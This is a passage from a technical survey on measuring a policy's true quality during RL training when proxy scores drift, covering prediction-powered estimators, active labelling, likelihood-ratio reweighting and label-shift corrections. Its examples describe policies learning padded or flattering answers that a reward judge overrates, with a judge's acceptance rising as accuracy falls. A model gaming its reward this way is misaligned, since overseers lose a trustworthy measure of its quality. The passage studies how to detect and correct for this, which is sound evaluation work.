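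*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) tested when to request labels for image classifiers that adapt to a changing stream of pictures. The system tracks a "budget debt", the number of labels it should have used by now minus the number it has used. It labels a batch when the batch's usefulness score passes a threshold based on recent batches. The threshold falls when the debt is positive and rises when it is negative, and a large positive debt forces a label. At an average of half a label per batch, this schedule produced lower error than spacing labels evenly or randomly.

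The method suits a drifting distribution, but that study used its labels to improve the classifier, not to estimate its accuracy. The trigger also favoured batches on which the classifier was confident, when an alarm should favour those on which it is uncertain. Only the pacing rule carries over to a training run, where it would stop an early alarm from using up the label reserve.

Triggers based on scores, length or KL leave the estimate at a triggered checkpoint unbiased, provided the evaluator still draws the outputs for labelling at random. Triggers based on the first labels bias the estimate. If the evaluator collects more labels only when the first 55 look bad, the extra labels correct unlucky samples but not lucky ones, so the estimates are too high on average. A confidence sequence stays valid under such a rule.

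### Choosing which outputs to label

Once a checkpoint has its share of the label budget, the evaluator can choose which outputs to label. Zrnic and Candès call this active inference, and the previous section described their rule of labelling in proportion to expected error. For pass-or-fail labels, the evaluator can measure uncertainty as 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the proxy's probability of a pass.

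In a survey about approval of politicians' messaging, active inference needed about 25% fewer labels than uniform sampling with the same predictions. It saved 20% to 25% in a protein study and more than 60% in an analysis of age and income in census data. The saving depends on how unevenly the errors are distributed, and was tiny in the earlier padded-answer example.

A sequential form of active inference goes through the outputs one at a time. The evaluator refits the predictive model after each batch of labels, updates the labelling probabilities, and paces the labelling so that the budget lasts. The estimate stays unbiased because the prediction and the labelling probability for each output depend only on earlier labels. In one survey experiment, the model began with 10 labelled examples. Active inference could do worse than uniform sampling if the model stayed fixed, but refitting it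 after every 100 labels required 30% to 35% fewer labels than uniform sampling.

Sfyraki and Wang (2026) question where that saving comes from in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*. They reran the original code on the survey data and varied how much the labelling probability depended on uncertainty. Ignoring uncertainty altogether gave slightly narrower intervals than the default half-and-half mixture. On two more real datasets and a synthetic one, the two settings gave similar intervals, though ignoring uncertainty was often slightly better.

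They also compared the mixture with a rule that quickly settles on a constant labelling rate. The two performed about equally well, and both beat uniform sampling with a model that never learned from the new labels. This suggests that most of the gain came from refitting the model and little from choosing which outputs to label. However, they proved only that a constant rate is best among rules that ignore the output at hand, so it remains open how much a good uncertainty estimate for that output could add.

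Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, try to make the choice of which outputs to label less sensitive to any single bad uncertainty estimate. OPAL fits a smooth curve from uncertainty to labelling probability, choosing the curve that minimises the estimated variance within the budget. It guards against huge weights without mixing in a fixed share of uniform sampling.

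On 19,596 chest X-rays, OPAL's effective sample size was nearly three times the number of labels. On a smaller set of breast cancer images with a weak classifier, OPAL still improved on using the labels alone, but labelling in proportion to uncertainty did not. In a simulation with a poor predictor and unequal groups, OPAL gave narrower intervals than the labels alone, while uniform and proportional labelling both gave wider ones.

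These experiments estimated odds ratios between two groups, and part of OPAL's advantage came from dividing labels well between the groups. An evaluator estimating one checkpoint's mean has no groups to divide labels between, so may gain less. Comparing two saved checkpoints is closer to the experiments, with each checkpoint as a group.

Active inference, its sequential form and OPAL all assume that the data come independently from one fixed distribution. A saved checkpoint's outputs on randomly drawn prompts satisfy this assumption, but a stream of outputs collected while the policy trains does not. When moving to a new checkpoint, the evaluator can reuse the model that predicts the size of the proxy's errors, but must start a new estimate. This model is least reliable on output styles it has never seen, which is a reason to mix in plenty of uniform sampling after a large policy change.

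### Splitting money between proxy scores and labels

Proxy scores are cheap, but generating and judging thousands of outputs at every checkpoint still costs money. Let a score cost c and a human label cost C. Minimising Var(f)/N + Var(e)/n for a fixed total cost gives the square-root rule:

n/N = √(c/C) × SD(e)/SD(f)

*Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) derives this form and estimates the two standard deviations from a pilot sample. *Causal Judge Evaluation* derives the same rule and adds a simple check. At the best split, the labels' share of the spending equals the labelled sample's share of the variance.

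In the running example, the ratio of the standard deviations is 0.5. If a label costs $5 and a score costs 1 cent, including generation, the rule gives one label per 45 scored outputs. The earlier design of 100 labels and 10,000 scores costs $600. Its labels account for 96% of the variance but only 83% of the spending, so it has too few labels. The same $600 would buy 110 labels and about 4,900 scores, which would lower the variance by only 5%.

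The mismatch was larger in the benchmark from *Causal Judge Evaluation*, where a label cost about 16 times as much as a score. With 1,000 scored prompts and 50 labels, the labels accounted for about 90% of the variance but 44% of the spending. The rule gives a labelling rate of 17% instead of 5%. The same money would then buy about 83 labels and 490 scores, and the variance would be about a quarter lower. Landesberg and Narayan had chosen 5% because it was cheap and enough to rank the policies adequately.

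The rule also has a version for one set of labels shared by P policies, which raises the best ratio of labels to prompts by a factor of √P. That version assumes the same rectifier holds for every policy. If each checkpoint needs its own, the evaluator should apply the original rule to each one.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that a proxy is worth paying for only if its mean squared error is less than C/(C + c) times the variance of the labels, where C is the cost of a label and c is the cost of a proxy score. When labels cost 500 times as much as scores, almost any proxy with a mean squared error below the label variance meets this condition. When the "human" label comes from a stronger model that costs twice as much as the proxy, the limit falls to two thirds of the label variance.

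Mean squared error includes the proxy's average bias, so their estimator unnecessarily penalizes a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount. Subtracting the most recent rectifier from the scores beforehand removes most of that penalty. Their active version labels every output whose expected error exceeds a cutoff and labels each of the others with probability proportional to its expected error. In simulations, it helped most when some outputs were much harder to judge than others. It also assumes a fixed distribution.

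An evaluator may also have several proxies, such as the reward model used in training and a stronger, more expensive judge. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the calculation to this case. The method chooses which proxies to query, alone or together, and how often, to minimise the variance without ever exceeding the budget.

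## Reusing old labels with likelihood-ratio weights

Training changes how often the policy produces each output, but it does not change the proxy's error on any particular output. If the evaluator knows how much more or less common each old labelled output has become, its error can count for more or less in the rectifier. The right weight is the likelihood ratio:

w = probability of the output under the current checkpoint / probability under the checkpoint that produced it

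Both probabilities are for the same prompt. The weighted estimate is then

mean of f over N current outputs − mean of w × e over n old labelled outputs

and it needs no fresh human labels.

### Why the weights remove the bias

For one prompt, write π₀(a) and πₜ(a) for the probabilities that the old and current checkpoints give to answer a. Then, summing over all possible answers,

E₀[w × e] = Σ π₀(a) × (πₜ(a)/π₀(a)) × e(a) = Σ πₜ(a) × e(a) = Eₜ[e]

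Eₜ[f] − E₀[w × e] = Eₜ[f] − Eₜ[e] = Eₜ[Y]

Averaging over prompts gives the same result for the whole evaluation. The proof uses four assumptions:

- **Raters judge a given output as they did before.** The evaluator can check this by asking the current raters to relabel a sample of old outputs.
- **The old and new prompts come from the same distribution.** If they don't, each weight also needs the ratio of the prompt's new frequency to its old one.
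- **There is overlap.** Outputs that the old policy could not produce never appear in the labelled sample, so no weight can represent them.
- **The ratios are correct.**

If the evaluator uses incorrect weights ŵ, the bias is E₀[(w − ŵ) × e]. Setting every ŵ to 1 gives the bias of the stale rectifier. Errors in the weights therefore add little bias where the proxy's average error is close to zero. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) builds on this property. It trains a model to predict human ratings, using a language-model judge's scores as one input, and then adds a weighted correction. The estimate is valid if either the rating model or the weights are good enough. Training against a proxy makes it risky to rely on the rating model, because the outputs with the largest weights are often those that the proxy overrates most.

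### The same estimator in survey statistics

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced PPI, includes this estimator as a corollary for "covariate shift", where the inputs change in frequency but the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same. The paper tests the corollary on census data by making the unlabelled sample 80% women. The weighted method needed 177 labels to detect a relationship between age and income, compared with 282 without predictions. The weights in that test depended on one binary variable with known shares. Weighting is much harder for a language model, where the input is the whole text of the prompt and output.

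*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference* reaches the same weights from the literature on missing data. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* puts labelled and unlabelled cases in one pool and weights each labelled case by the odds that a case like it is unlabelled. With n old labelled outputs and N current ones, those odds are

N × πₜ(a) / (n × π₀(a)) = (N/n) × w

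and the constant N/n disappears once the weights are divided by their sum. The method also multiplies the proxy terms by a tuned factor, like λ in PPI++. Tuning is safe here because, after weighting, the proxy's mean on the old outputs has the same expectation as its mean on the current ones. In large samples, the tuned estimate is at least as precise as one from the weighted labels alone.

As when items have unequal chances of being labelled, the evaluator can divide the sum of w × e by n (the Horvitz–Thompson form) or by the sum of the weights (the Hájek form, known as self-normalised in importance sampling). Datta and Polson also connect the prediction-powered estimator to importance sampling, which uses a sample from one distribution in place of a sample from another.

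### A worked example with three kinds of output

Suppose the policy writes plain, padded and flattering answers, and the proxy overrates the padded and flattering ones. The share of each kind changes as follows between checkpoints 0 and 1.

| Kind of answer | Share at checkpoint 0 | Share at checkpoint 1 | Weight | Mean proxy error | Contribution to the weighted rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
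| Plain | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Padded | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| Flattering | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.060 |

The mean error rises from 0.02 at checkpoint 0 to 0.076 at checkpoint 1. The mean proxy score at checkpoint 1 is 0.72, so true quality is 0.72 − 0.076 = 0.644. The weighted rectifier gives this value, but the stale one still subtracts 0.02 and gives 0.70.

The weights cost precision. Of the 400 old labels, only about 20 are on flattering answers, and those 20 now carry 30% of the total weight. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

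(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

which is about 156 here. If the errors vary equally within each kind and have an overall standard deviation of 0.20 at checkpoint 0, the self-normalised estimate has an interval of ±0.036. About 140 fresh labels would give the same precision. The effective sample size is slightly too optimistic because it ignores the errors themselves, and here the largest weights fall on errors far from the average. It also falls as the policy moves further from the old checkpoint, often very quickly.

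Self-normalising helps when the old sample happens to contain too many or too few of the heavily weighted outputs. Suppose the 400 labels cover 30 flattering answers instead of 20, plus 100 padded and 270 plain ones, and each kind shows its average error. Dividing by 400 gives a rectifier of 0.106, while dividing by the sum of the weights gives 0.093, closer to the true 0.076. Over repeated samples, self-normalising narrows the interval from ±0.041 to ±0.036 and adds a bias of only about 0.0005. Also, if the proxy overrates every output by 0.30, the self-normalised rectifier is exactly 0.30 whatever the weights.

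Real policies assign probabilities to individual answers rather than to kinds of answers. One flattering answer might have a weight of 2 and another a weight of 10. The weights still average 6 across all of checkpoint 0's flattering answers, so the estimate remains unbiased, but the extra variation lowers the effective sample size below 156.

### Computing the weights

A language model writes an output one token at a time, and the output's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Sums of logarithms are easier to handle than products of hundreds of small numbers, so the calculation goes as follows:

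1. When a checkpoint writes outputs for labelling, save the prompts, the exact tokens, the log-probability of each token under the sampling settings in use, and the checkpoint itself.
2. Run the current checkpoint over each stored prompt and output, without sampling, and record the log-probability it gives each output token.
3. For each output, add up the log-probabilities under each checkpoint, including the token that ends the output, and subtract the old sum from the new one. The result is log w.
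4. Subtract the largest log w from all of them to avoid numerical overflow, exponentiate, and divide by the total so that the weights sum to one.
5. Take the weighted average of the errors as the rectifier, and subtract it from the current mean proxy score.

With normalised weights vᵢ, the variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(f)/N + sum of vᵢ² × (eᵢ − rectifier)²

If the labelled sample includes several outputs to one prompt, the evaluator should add up their terms vᵢ × (eᵢ − rectifier) before squaring.

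Small errors in log-probabilities matter because they accumulate over the tokens. A 200-token answer has a weight of 6 if the current checkpoint's log-probabilities for its tokens are, on average, only 0.009 higher than the old checkpoint's. A consistent error of 0.001 per token would change that weight by 22%. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan tested a clone policy that was the base model with a different random seed. Every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100% of the labels, but with recomputed log-probabilities the effective sample size was 26%. They note that the reliability of log-probabilities depends on how the model's API computes them.

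An evaluator with access to the training run can do better by using the same software, numerical precision and sampling settings for both sums. Two checks take little work. First, recomputing the old checkpoint's log-probabilities for its own outputs should reproduce the stored values, so that every weight is 1. Second, the weights between two different checkpoints should average about 1 before normalising. In the example with 400 labels, their average should usually fall between 0.88 and 1.12. An average well outside the expected range suggests wrong ratios or poor overlap.

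Some old outputs may also have been more likely to be labelled than others, either by design or because raters skipped the difficult ones. Guerdan and colleagues handle skipped ratings by dividing the likelihood ratio by the probability that a rater completes the rating. An output with a likelihood ratio of 6 and a 50% chance of getting a label has a weight of 12. They estimate both the ratio and the probability from data, and use separate parts of the data to fit the weights and to compute the estimate.

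The same ratios can also be used to update the proxy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights old human comparisons to refit the reward model after each policy update, without new samples or labels. Refitting produces a new f, and the labels used to fit it are no longer independent of its errors.

### When log-probabilities are unavailable

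Many commercial models do not reveal the probability of a given text, which likelihood-ratio weights require. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives the likelihood-ratio estimator for language models, then replaces its weights with ones based on similarity of meaning. The method converts each prompt and output into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It then weights the old labelled outputs so that, as a collection, they are as close as possible to the current outputs. Closeness is measured by optimal transport, which is based on how far one collection must be moved to match the other.

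The solution to the basic form of this problem assigns each current output's share of the weight to the nearest labelled output, because nothing limits how much weight a labelled output can receive. If the embedding places flattering answers near one another, the weight of the 30% of current answers that flatter will go to the 20 old flattering ones, whose weights will average 6, as in the example.

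This method doesn't need correct likelihoods, but it assumes that outputs with similar embeddings have similar proxy errors. That assumption may fail if a small change in wording causes a proxy error but barely changes the embedding. Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth if either the reweighted old outputs converge to the current distribution or the proxy converges to the human label.

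### Pooling labels from several checkpoints

By the middle of a run, the evaluator may have labels from several earlier checkpoints. Weighting each label against the checkpoint that produced it is valid but wasteful. It is usually better to treat the whole collection as a sample from one mixture. If checkpoint j supplied nⱼ of the n labels, the weight of answer a is

w = πₜ(a) / Σ (nⱼ/n) × πⱼ(a)

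where the sum runs over the checkpoints that supplied labels. The proof is the same as before, with the mixture in place of π₀.

Suppose the evaluator adds 100 fresh labels from checkpoint 1 to the 400 from checkpoint 0. Plain, padded and flattering answers then make up 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10 of the pool, their weights become 0.48, 1.43 and 3, and the effective sample size is 309. Weighting the two sets separately and combining the estimates optimally would give an effective sample size of only 156 + 100 = 256. Pooling does better because a flattering answer from checkpoint 0 is one of about 50 flattering answers in the pool, so it gets a smaller weight than it would if the checkpoint 0 labels were weighted separately.

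Including the current checkpoint in the pool also limits the weights. A fifth of the labels come from checkpoint 1, so the denominator is at least a fifth of πₜ(a) and no weight can exceed 5. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes a method that uses the same kind of denominator to stabilise the weights on data from the old distribution alone, but this adds some bias. Here the data come from the mixture, so the weights add no bias.

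This method takes extra computation because every labelled output needs a log-probability under every checkpoint in the mixture. The values stored when the output was sampled are not enough, so the evaluator has to keep the old checkpoints. The number of labels taken from each checkpoint should also not depend on the labels' values.

### Weighting by the proxy score alone

The full likelihood ratio includes many changes that have nothing to do with the proxy's error. The policy may have changed its favourite opening phrase, for example, and every such change makes the weights more variable. If the policy is an exact tilt of the old one, these changes are absent, and the weight depends only on the prompt and the score:

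w = exp(t × f) / Z

The evaluator can estimate Z for each prompt by averaging exp(t × f) over many of the old policy's outputs to that prompt, which requires scores but no labels. For best-of-n sampling from the old checkpoint, the weight is n × uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the fraction of the old policy's outputs to the same prompt that score lower. The evaluator doesn't need token probabilities to compute this weight. With n = 4, a median output has a weight of 0.5 and the best has a weight of almost 4.

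For a trained policy, the evaluator can instead divide the scores into bins and weight each old output by its bin's current share of outputs divided by that bin's old share. This is valid if the mean error at each score is unchanged. Exact tilting guarantees this only within each prompt, so using one set of bins for all prompts also assumes that the differences between prompts don't matter.

Score weights can keep a high effective sample size and still give wrong estimates. In the three-kinds example, the mean score rises by 0.10. If scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.40, the effective sample size is about 376 out of 400. But if the slope of Y on f at checkpoint 0 is 0.875, as before, the weights raise the estimated mean error only from 0.02 to 0.0325 and put quality at 0.69, when the true value is 0.644. Training has made flattering answers more common than their scores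 alone would explain, and score weights don't correct for this. *Causal Judge Evaluation* smooths its likelihood ratios by making them vary monotonically with the judge's score. This raised the effective sample size from under 1% to over 80%, but the resulting estimates still ranked pairs of policies no better than chance.

Plotting log w against the score is a direct check for tilting. Under an exact tilt, log w equals t × f minus a constant for the prompt, so each prompt's points should fall on a straight line, with the same slope t for every prompt. Wide scatter around these lines means that the policy has changed in ways the score does not capture. The scatter may be harmless, but confirming that requires labels.

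### The rival assumption: fixed error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction, mentioned earlier, assumes instead that the judge's error rates stay fixed and only the proportion of good outputs changes. Kimura and Hino call this target shift, and others call it label shift. The likelihood ratio then depends on the true label alone. For a pass-or-fail judge, the correction is

accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

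where sensitivity is the share of correct answers the judge passes and specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails. Both come from old labels.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction when the labelled and test data differ in accuracy. Its simulations used a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7. True accuracy was 0.5 in the test data and varied from 0.25 to 0.75 in the labelled data. The Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased throughout, while the ordinary prediction-powered estimate was biased whenever the two accuracies differed.

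The assumption suits data in which the mix of cases changes for reasons unrelated to the model scoring them. In the 2023 PPI paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues used labelled images from 2013 to count plankton in images from 2014. The main change between the years was the ratio of plankton to debris, and their corrected interval contained the true count. The assumption is less suited to a policy trained against a judge, because the policy adapts to the judge.

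Suppose a judge starts with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and 60% of the policy's answers are correct, so the judge passes 62% of all answers. The share of correct answers then rises to 80% in one of two ways. In the first, training makes passing answers more common and failing answers rarer, without changing the mix of answers within either group on any prompt. In the second, the policy gives more correct answers and the judge's error rates stay the same.

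| How the policy changed | Pass rate | True accuracy | Stale rectifier | Weights based on the verdict | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by the judge's verdict | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| More correct answers, same error rates | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In the first row, selection by the verdict keeps the share of correct answers among those that pass at 87%, so weights based on the verdict are right. But the judge passes most of the wrong answers that remain, so specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.42 and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives an estimated accuracy of 100%. In the second row, the error rates are fixed, so the Rogan–Gladen correction is right and the verdict-based weights are wrong. Correct likelihood ratios for whole outputs would give 0.80 in both rows, because they do not assume that either the share of correct answers among those that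 pass or the error rates stay fixed.

Wang's experiments with frozen judges, described earlier, resemble the first row more than the second, and the damage there was worse. In the run where acceptance rose while accuracy fell, the judge must have accepted at least 88% of the wrong answers by the end. At the start, it accepted only about 36% of them, assuming it accepted nearly all the correct answers.

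Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style or prompt type can change the error rates, and suggest estimating these rates separately for groups such as short and long answers. Grouping would help if training only made long answers more common, but not if it also made the wrong answers within each group more convincing to the judge.

Even with fixed error rates, the correction can be noisy because its variance is divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1)², which is small when the judge is weak. Lee and colleagues compare it with using the same number of human labels on the test outputs, without the judge. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can be more precise, even in the most favorable case, where the evaluated model's accuracy is 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini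 was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Graded ratings need even more labels. The two error rates become a table of the probabilities that the judge gives each grade, for each human grade, and the evaluator needs enough old labels at every grade to fill it in. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 items on a six-point scale, with 200 labelled items for calibration. The judge put 312 items in a middle category that actually contained 250, and the correction reduced the count to 265. For continuous ratings, *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) estimates the ratio as a function of the rating, using old labelled data and new unlabelled data. This method also assumes that outputs with the same human rating look the same before and after the shift, but training against the proxy tends to violate that assumption.

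## How quickly the weights become useless as the policy moves

Estimates that use likelihood-ratio weights can lose most of their precision after a modest change in the policy. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, 400 old labels can be equivalent to only about 54 fresh ones, and at 3 nats they can be equivalent to a single fresh label.

### From KL divergence to effective sample size

With n labels, the numerator of the effective sample size, (sum of the weights)², is close to n², because the weights average 1. The denominator, the sum of the squared weights, is close to n × E₀[w²]. Since the mean of w is 1, E₀[w²] equals 1 plus the variance of w. That variance is called the chi-squared divergence:

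χ² = E₀[(w − 1)²]

effective sample size / n = 1 / (1 + χ²)

In the example with plain, padded and flattering answers, χ² is 1.57, so the share is 39%, or 156 of 400 labels.

Training logs usually report KL, not χ², and converting one to the other requires an assumption about the weights. Suppose log w is normally distributed with variance s². For w to average 1, the mean of log w must be −s²/2. The KL divergence is then s²/2, E₀[w²] is exp(s²), and

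effective sample size / n = exp(−2 × KL)

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) derives this formula for single-token ratios, and the same algebra applies to whole answers. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the share cannot exceed exp(−KL), whatever the distribution of the weights. This is because E₀[w²] equals Eₜ[w], and the log of Eₜ[w] is at least Eₜ[log w], which is the KL divergence.

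| KL from the labelled checkpoint | Share left, log-normal weights | Out of 400 labels | Most that any weights could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 82% | 327 | 362 |
| 0.5 nats | 37% | 147 | 243 |
| 1 nat | 13.5% | 54 | 147 |
| 2 nats | 1.8% | 7 | 54 |
| 3 nats | 0.25% | 1 | 20 |

The KL here is the total for a whole answer. If a log gives an average per token, the evaluator has to multiply it by the number of tokens in the answer. If raters could produce 100 fresh labels, the 400 old ones would be the better choice only while their effective sample size stays above 100, a quarter of their number. For log-normal weights, that means a KL below about 0.7 nats.

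Best-of-n sampling loses labels more slowly. Its weights, given earlier, can never exceed n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives its divergences as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n and χ² = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)

so the share left is (2n − 1)/n². For best-of-16, the KL is 1.8 nats and the share is 12%, or 48 of 400 labels, whereas log-normal weights at the same KL would leave 10. Log-normal weights have no upper limit, and a few enormous ones dominate the sum of squares. But a bound only delays the loss. Best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.9 nats and leaves less than one label out of 400.

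 For large n, the share is about 2/n, so doubling n roughly halves the value of the old labels.

### Why long answers lose their value first

An answer's weight is a product of token ratios, so small changes to each token's probability compound as the answer gets longer. Suppose training has changed each token's log-probability by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, or typically about 10% in probability. Each token then adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats of KL. If the changes are independent, 400 labelled answers of 100 tokens each are as informative as 147 fresh ones. At 200 tokens they are as informative as 54, and at 600 tokens as informative as one.

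*VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect as a variance that grows exponentially with length. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) calls the gradient based on whole-answer weights usually intractable, because the probabilities of whole answers vary over such a large range.

Many training algorithms avoid the product of the token ratios by weighting each token separately. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this adjusts the probability of the next token given the text so far, but not how often that text occurs. A human label applies to a whole answer, so the evaluator needs the whole product. Replacing the product with 1 plus the sum of the token log-ratios works only when that sum is small; for example, it turns a weight of 6 into 2.8.

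### How fast the weights decayed in real runs

Li and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In one set of runs, the training data always came from the initial weights, so the gap between the sampling policy and the trained policy kept growing. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below one half at step 11. This was earlier than the step 14 predicted by the log-normal formula, because a few tokens had very large ratios.

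Whole-answer weights would have failed sooner. At step 11, the average log-ratio was −0.15 nats per token, or −15 nats over 100 tokens. Li and colleagues found that the log-ratio of the whole response grew in size by about 0.7 nats per step on the model with 0.6 billion parameters. If the weights were log-normal, ten steps at that rate would reduce the effective sample size to less than a millionth of the original. The first few steps would probably reduce it less, because the average log-ratio grew with the square of the distance the parameters had moved. The decline would also be slower at a lower learning rate, because halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps the parameters took to move the same distance.

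*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked whole-answer weights while training Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with data up to 10 steps old. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed before the KL divergence between the sampling and training policies spiked and accuracy dropped sharply.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest ratios in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. They compared the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to its answers with and without a critique of its previous attempt in the prompt. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the difference averaged 0.129 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.55. Over a whole answer it averaged 142 nats, a factor of more than 10⁶¹, and they concluded that weighting whole answers was infeasible. The comparison involves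 one model with two prompts, so it is weak evidence of how quickly checkpoints drift apart, but it shows how a modest difference per token accumulates over a long solution.

Weights can work well when answers are short and checkpoints are close together. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic with single-letter answers. To predict how much more often the model would follow a user's wrong hint, they sampled responses before each of 100 updates and computed the covariance between the likelihood ratio for that update and whether the response followed the hint. The sum of these covariances closely matched the change they measured on separate samples.

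That method needs newly scored responses before every update, so it does not make old human labels usable. Soubki and colleagues could score the responses automatically. An evaluator with labels only from checkpoint 0 could multiply the ratios for all 100 updates, but the product would be the same unstable ratio obtained by comparing the first and last checkpoints directly.

### When the software changes the ratio

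Most reinforcement learning systems use one program to generate answers and another to compute gradients. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load identical weights, because they do the arithmetic in a different order or at a different precision. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average difference in token probability was small, but the largest could reach 1.0, the maximum possible. In some positions, the two programs gave the highest probability to different tokens.

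Li and colleagues measured how such differences add up. When the generating program stored the model in an 8-bit format to save memory, its log-probabilities differed from the training program's by about 0.02 nats per token. On long responses the total was 8.9 nats, so a weight that should have been exactly 1 would be off by a factor of more than 7,000. With the usual 16-bit format, the difference was below 0.001 nats per token.

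In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, the clone policy had an effective sample size of only 26%, which software mismatch could explain. If the weights are log-normal, random errors with a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats per answer would be enough to produce that figure.

The mismatch can be small. In the runs that *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports, the effective sample size stayed above 95%, even in a run whose reward collapsed. A high effective sample size is therefore no evidence that the policy is healthy.

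For an evaluator, the correct denominator is the probability under the system that actually wrote the labelled answer. The correct numerator is the probability under the system that writes the current answers. Both are normally the generating program, so the log-probabilities should come from there, not from the training program. Several other details can make the recorded probabilities wrong:

- **Truncated sampling.** If the generator ignores unlikely tokens, it must report probabilities after that step, not before.
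- **Retokenisation.** Converting an answer to text and back can split it into different tokens, which is why the evaluator has to save the exact tokens.
- **Updates during generation.** Some systems load new weights while an answer is still being written. Each token then needs its probability under the version that produced it.
- **Filtering.** If the system drops answers with certain rewards or postpones long ones, the remaining answers no longer follow the recorded probabilities.

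*PipelineRL* (2025) notes that in most practical systems the policy that generates the samples differs somewhat from the policy being trained, and that engineers usually respond by limiting the weights.

### What it costs to limit the weights

Limiting the weights makes the estimate more precise, but for a different policy. Shen and colleagues show that replacing w with any function of w amounts to sampling from a new distribution, which is generally neither the old policy nor the current one. The weighted rectifier then estimates the proxy's mean error on that distribution.

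The table applies several remedies to the three-kinds example, where true quality is 0.644. The weights are normalised in every row.

| Weights | Weight of a flattering answer | Effective sample size | Estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ratio | 6 | 156 | 0.644 ± 0.036 | 0 |
| Relative, 20% current policy | 3 | 255 | 0.668 ± 0.028 | +0.024 |
| Clipped at 2 | 2 | 264 | 0.675 ± 0.026 | +0.031 |
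| Square root | 2.4 | 322 | 0.679 ± 0.025 | +0.035 |
| Length-normalised, 200 tokens | 1.01 | 400 | 0.700 ± 0.021 | +0.056 |
| None (stale rectifier) | 1 | 400 | 0.700 ± 0.021 | +0.056 |

Every remedy narrows the interval and raises the estimate. Limiting the weights mostly affects answers that training has made much more common, which the proxy tends to overrate. Here the full ratio has the smallest overall error because the policy has moved by only 0.47 nats. After a larger move, the full ratio's variance could make it less accurate than a biased alternative.

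**Clipping** replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. Li and colleagues clip token ratios at 2, and Huang and colleagues clip whole-answer weights at 8. The bias depends on how much of the current policy's probability the cap removes. With log-normal weights, a cap of 2 removes 35% at 1 nat and 70% at 3 nats, and a cap of 8 still removes about half at 3 nats. The evaluator can estimate this loss by subtracting the average clipped weight, before normalising, from 1.

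Raising the weights *w* to a power *a* between 0 and 1 pulls them all towards 1. If log *w* and the proxy error are jointly normal, this removes exactly a fraction *a* of the stale rectifier's bias, and the effective share of labels is exp(−2*a*² × KL). With 400 labels and a KL of 3 nats, taking the square root of the weights raises the effective number of labels from 1 to 89 but leaves half the bias. A power of 0.1 raises it to 377 but leaves nine tenths of the bias.

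**Length-normalised ratios** use the average log-ratio per token, which is the same as raising the weight to the power 1/T for an answer of T tokens. This removes almost none of the bias and hides changes in length. If every token has a ratio of 1.01, the correct weight is 2.7 for an answer of 100 tokens and 54 for one of 400, but both get a normalised weight of 1.01. Shen and colleagues identify this as a length-dependent bias.

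**Relative weights** use the mixture of current and old policies as the denominator, even though all the labels are old. The weights in the table gave an unbiased estimate earlier, when a fifth of the labels came from the current checkpoint, but without those labels the estimate is biased.

Pareto smoothed importance sampling, a tail-fitting method from Vehtari and colleagues, fits a smooth curve to the largest weights and replaces only those weights with values from the curve. This reduces the influence of one or two extreme labels and usually adds less bias than capping the weights at a low value. The curve's shape parameter measures how heavy the tail is, and a value above about 0.7 is a warning that the estimate is unreliable.

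### Why training tolerates what measurement cannot

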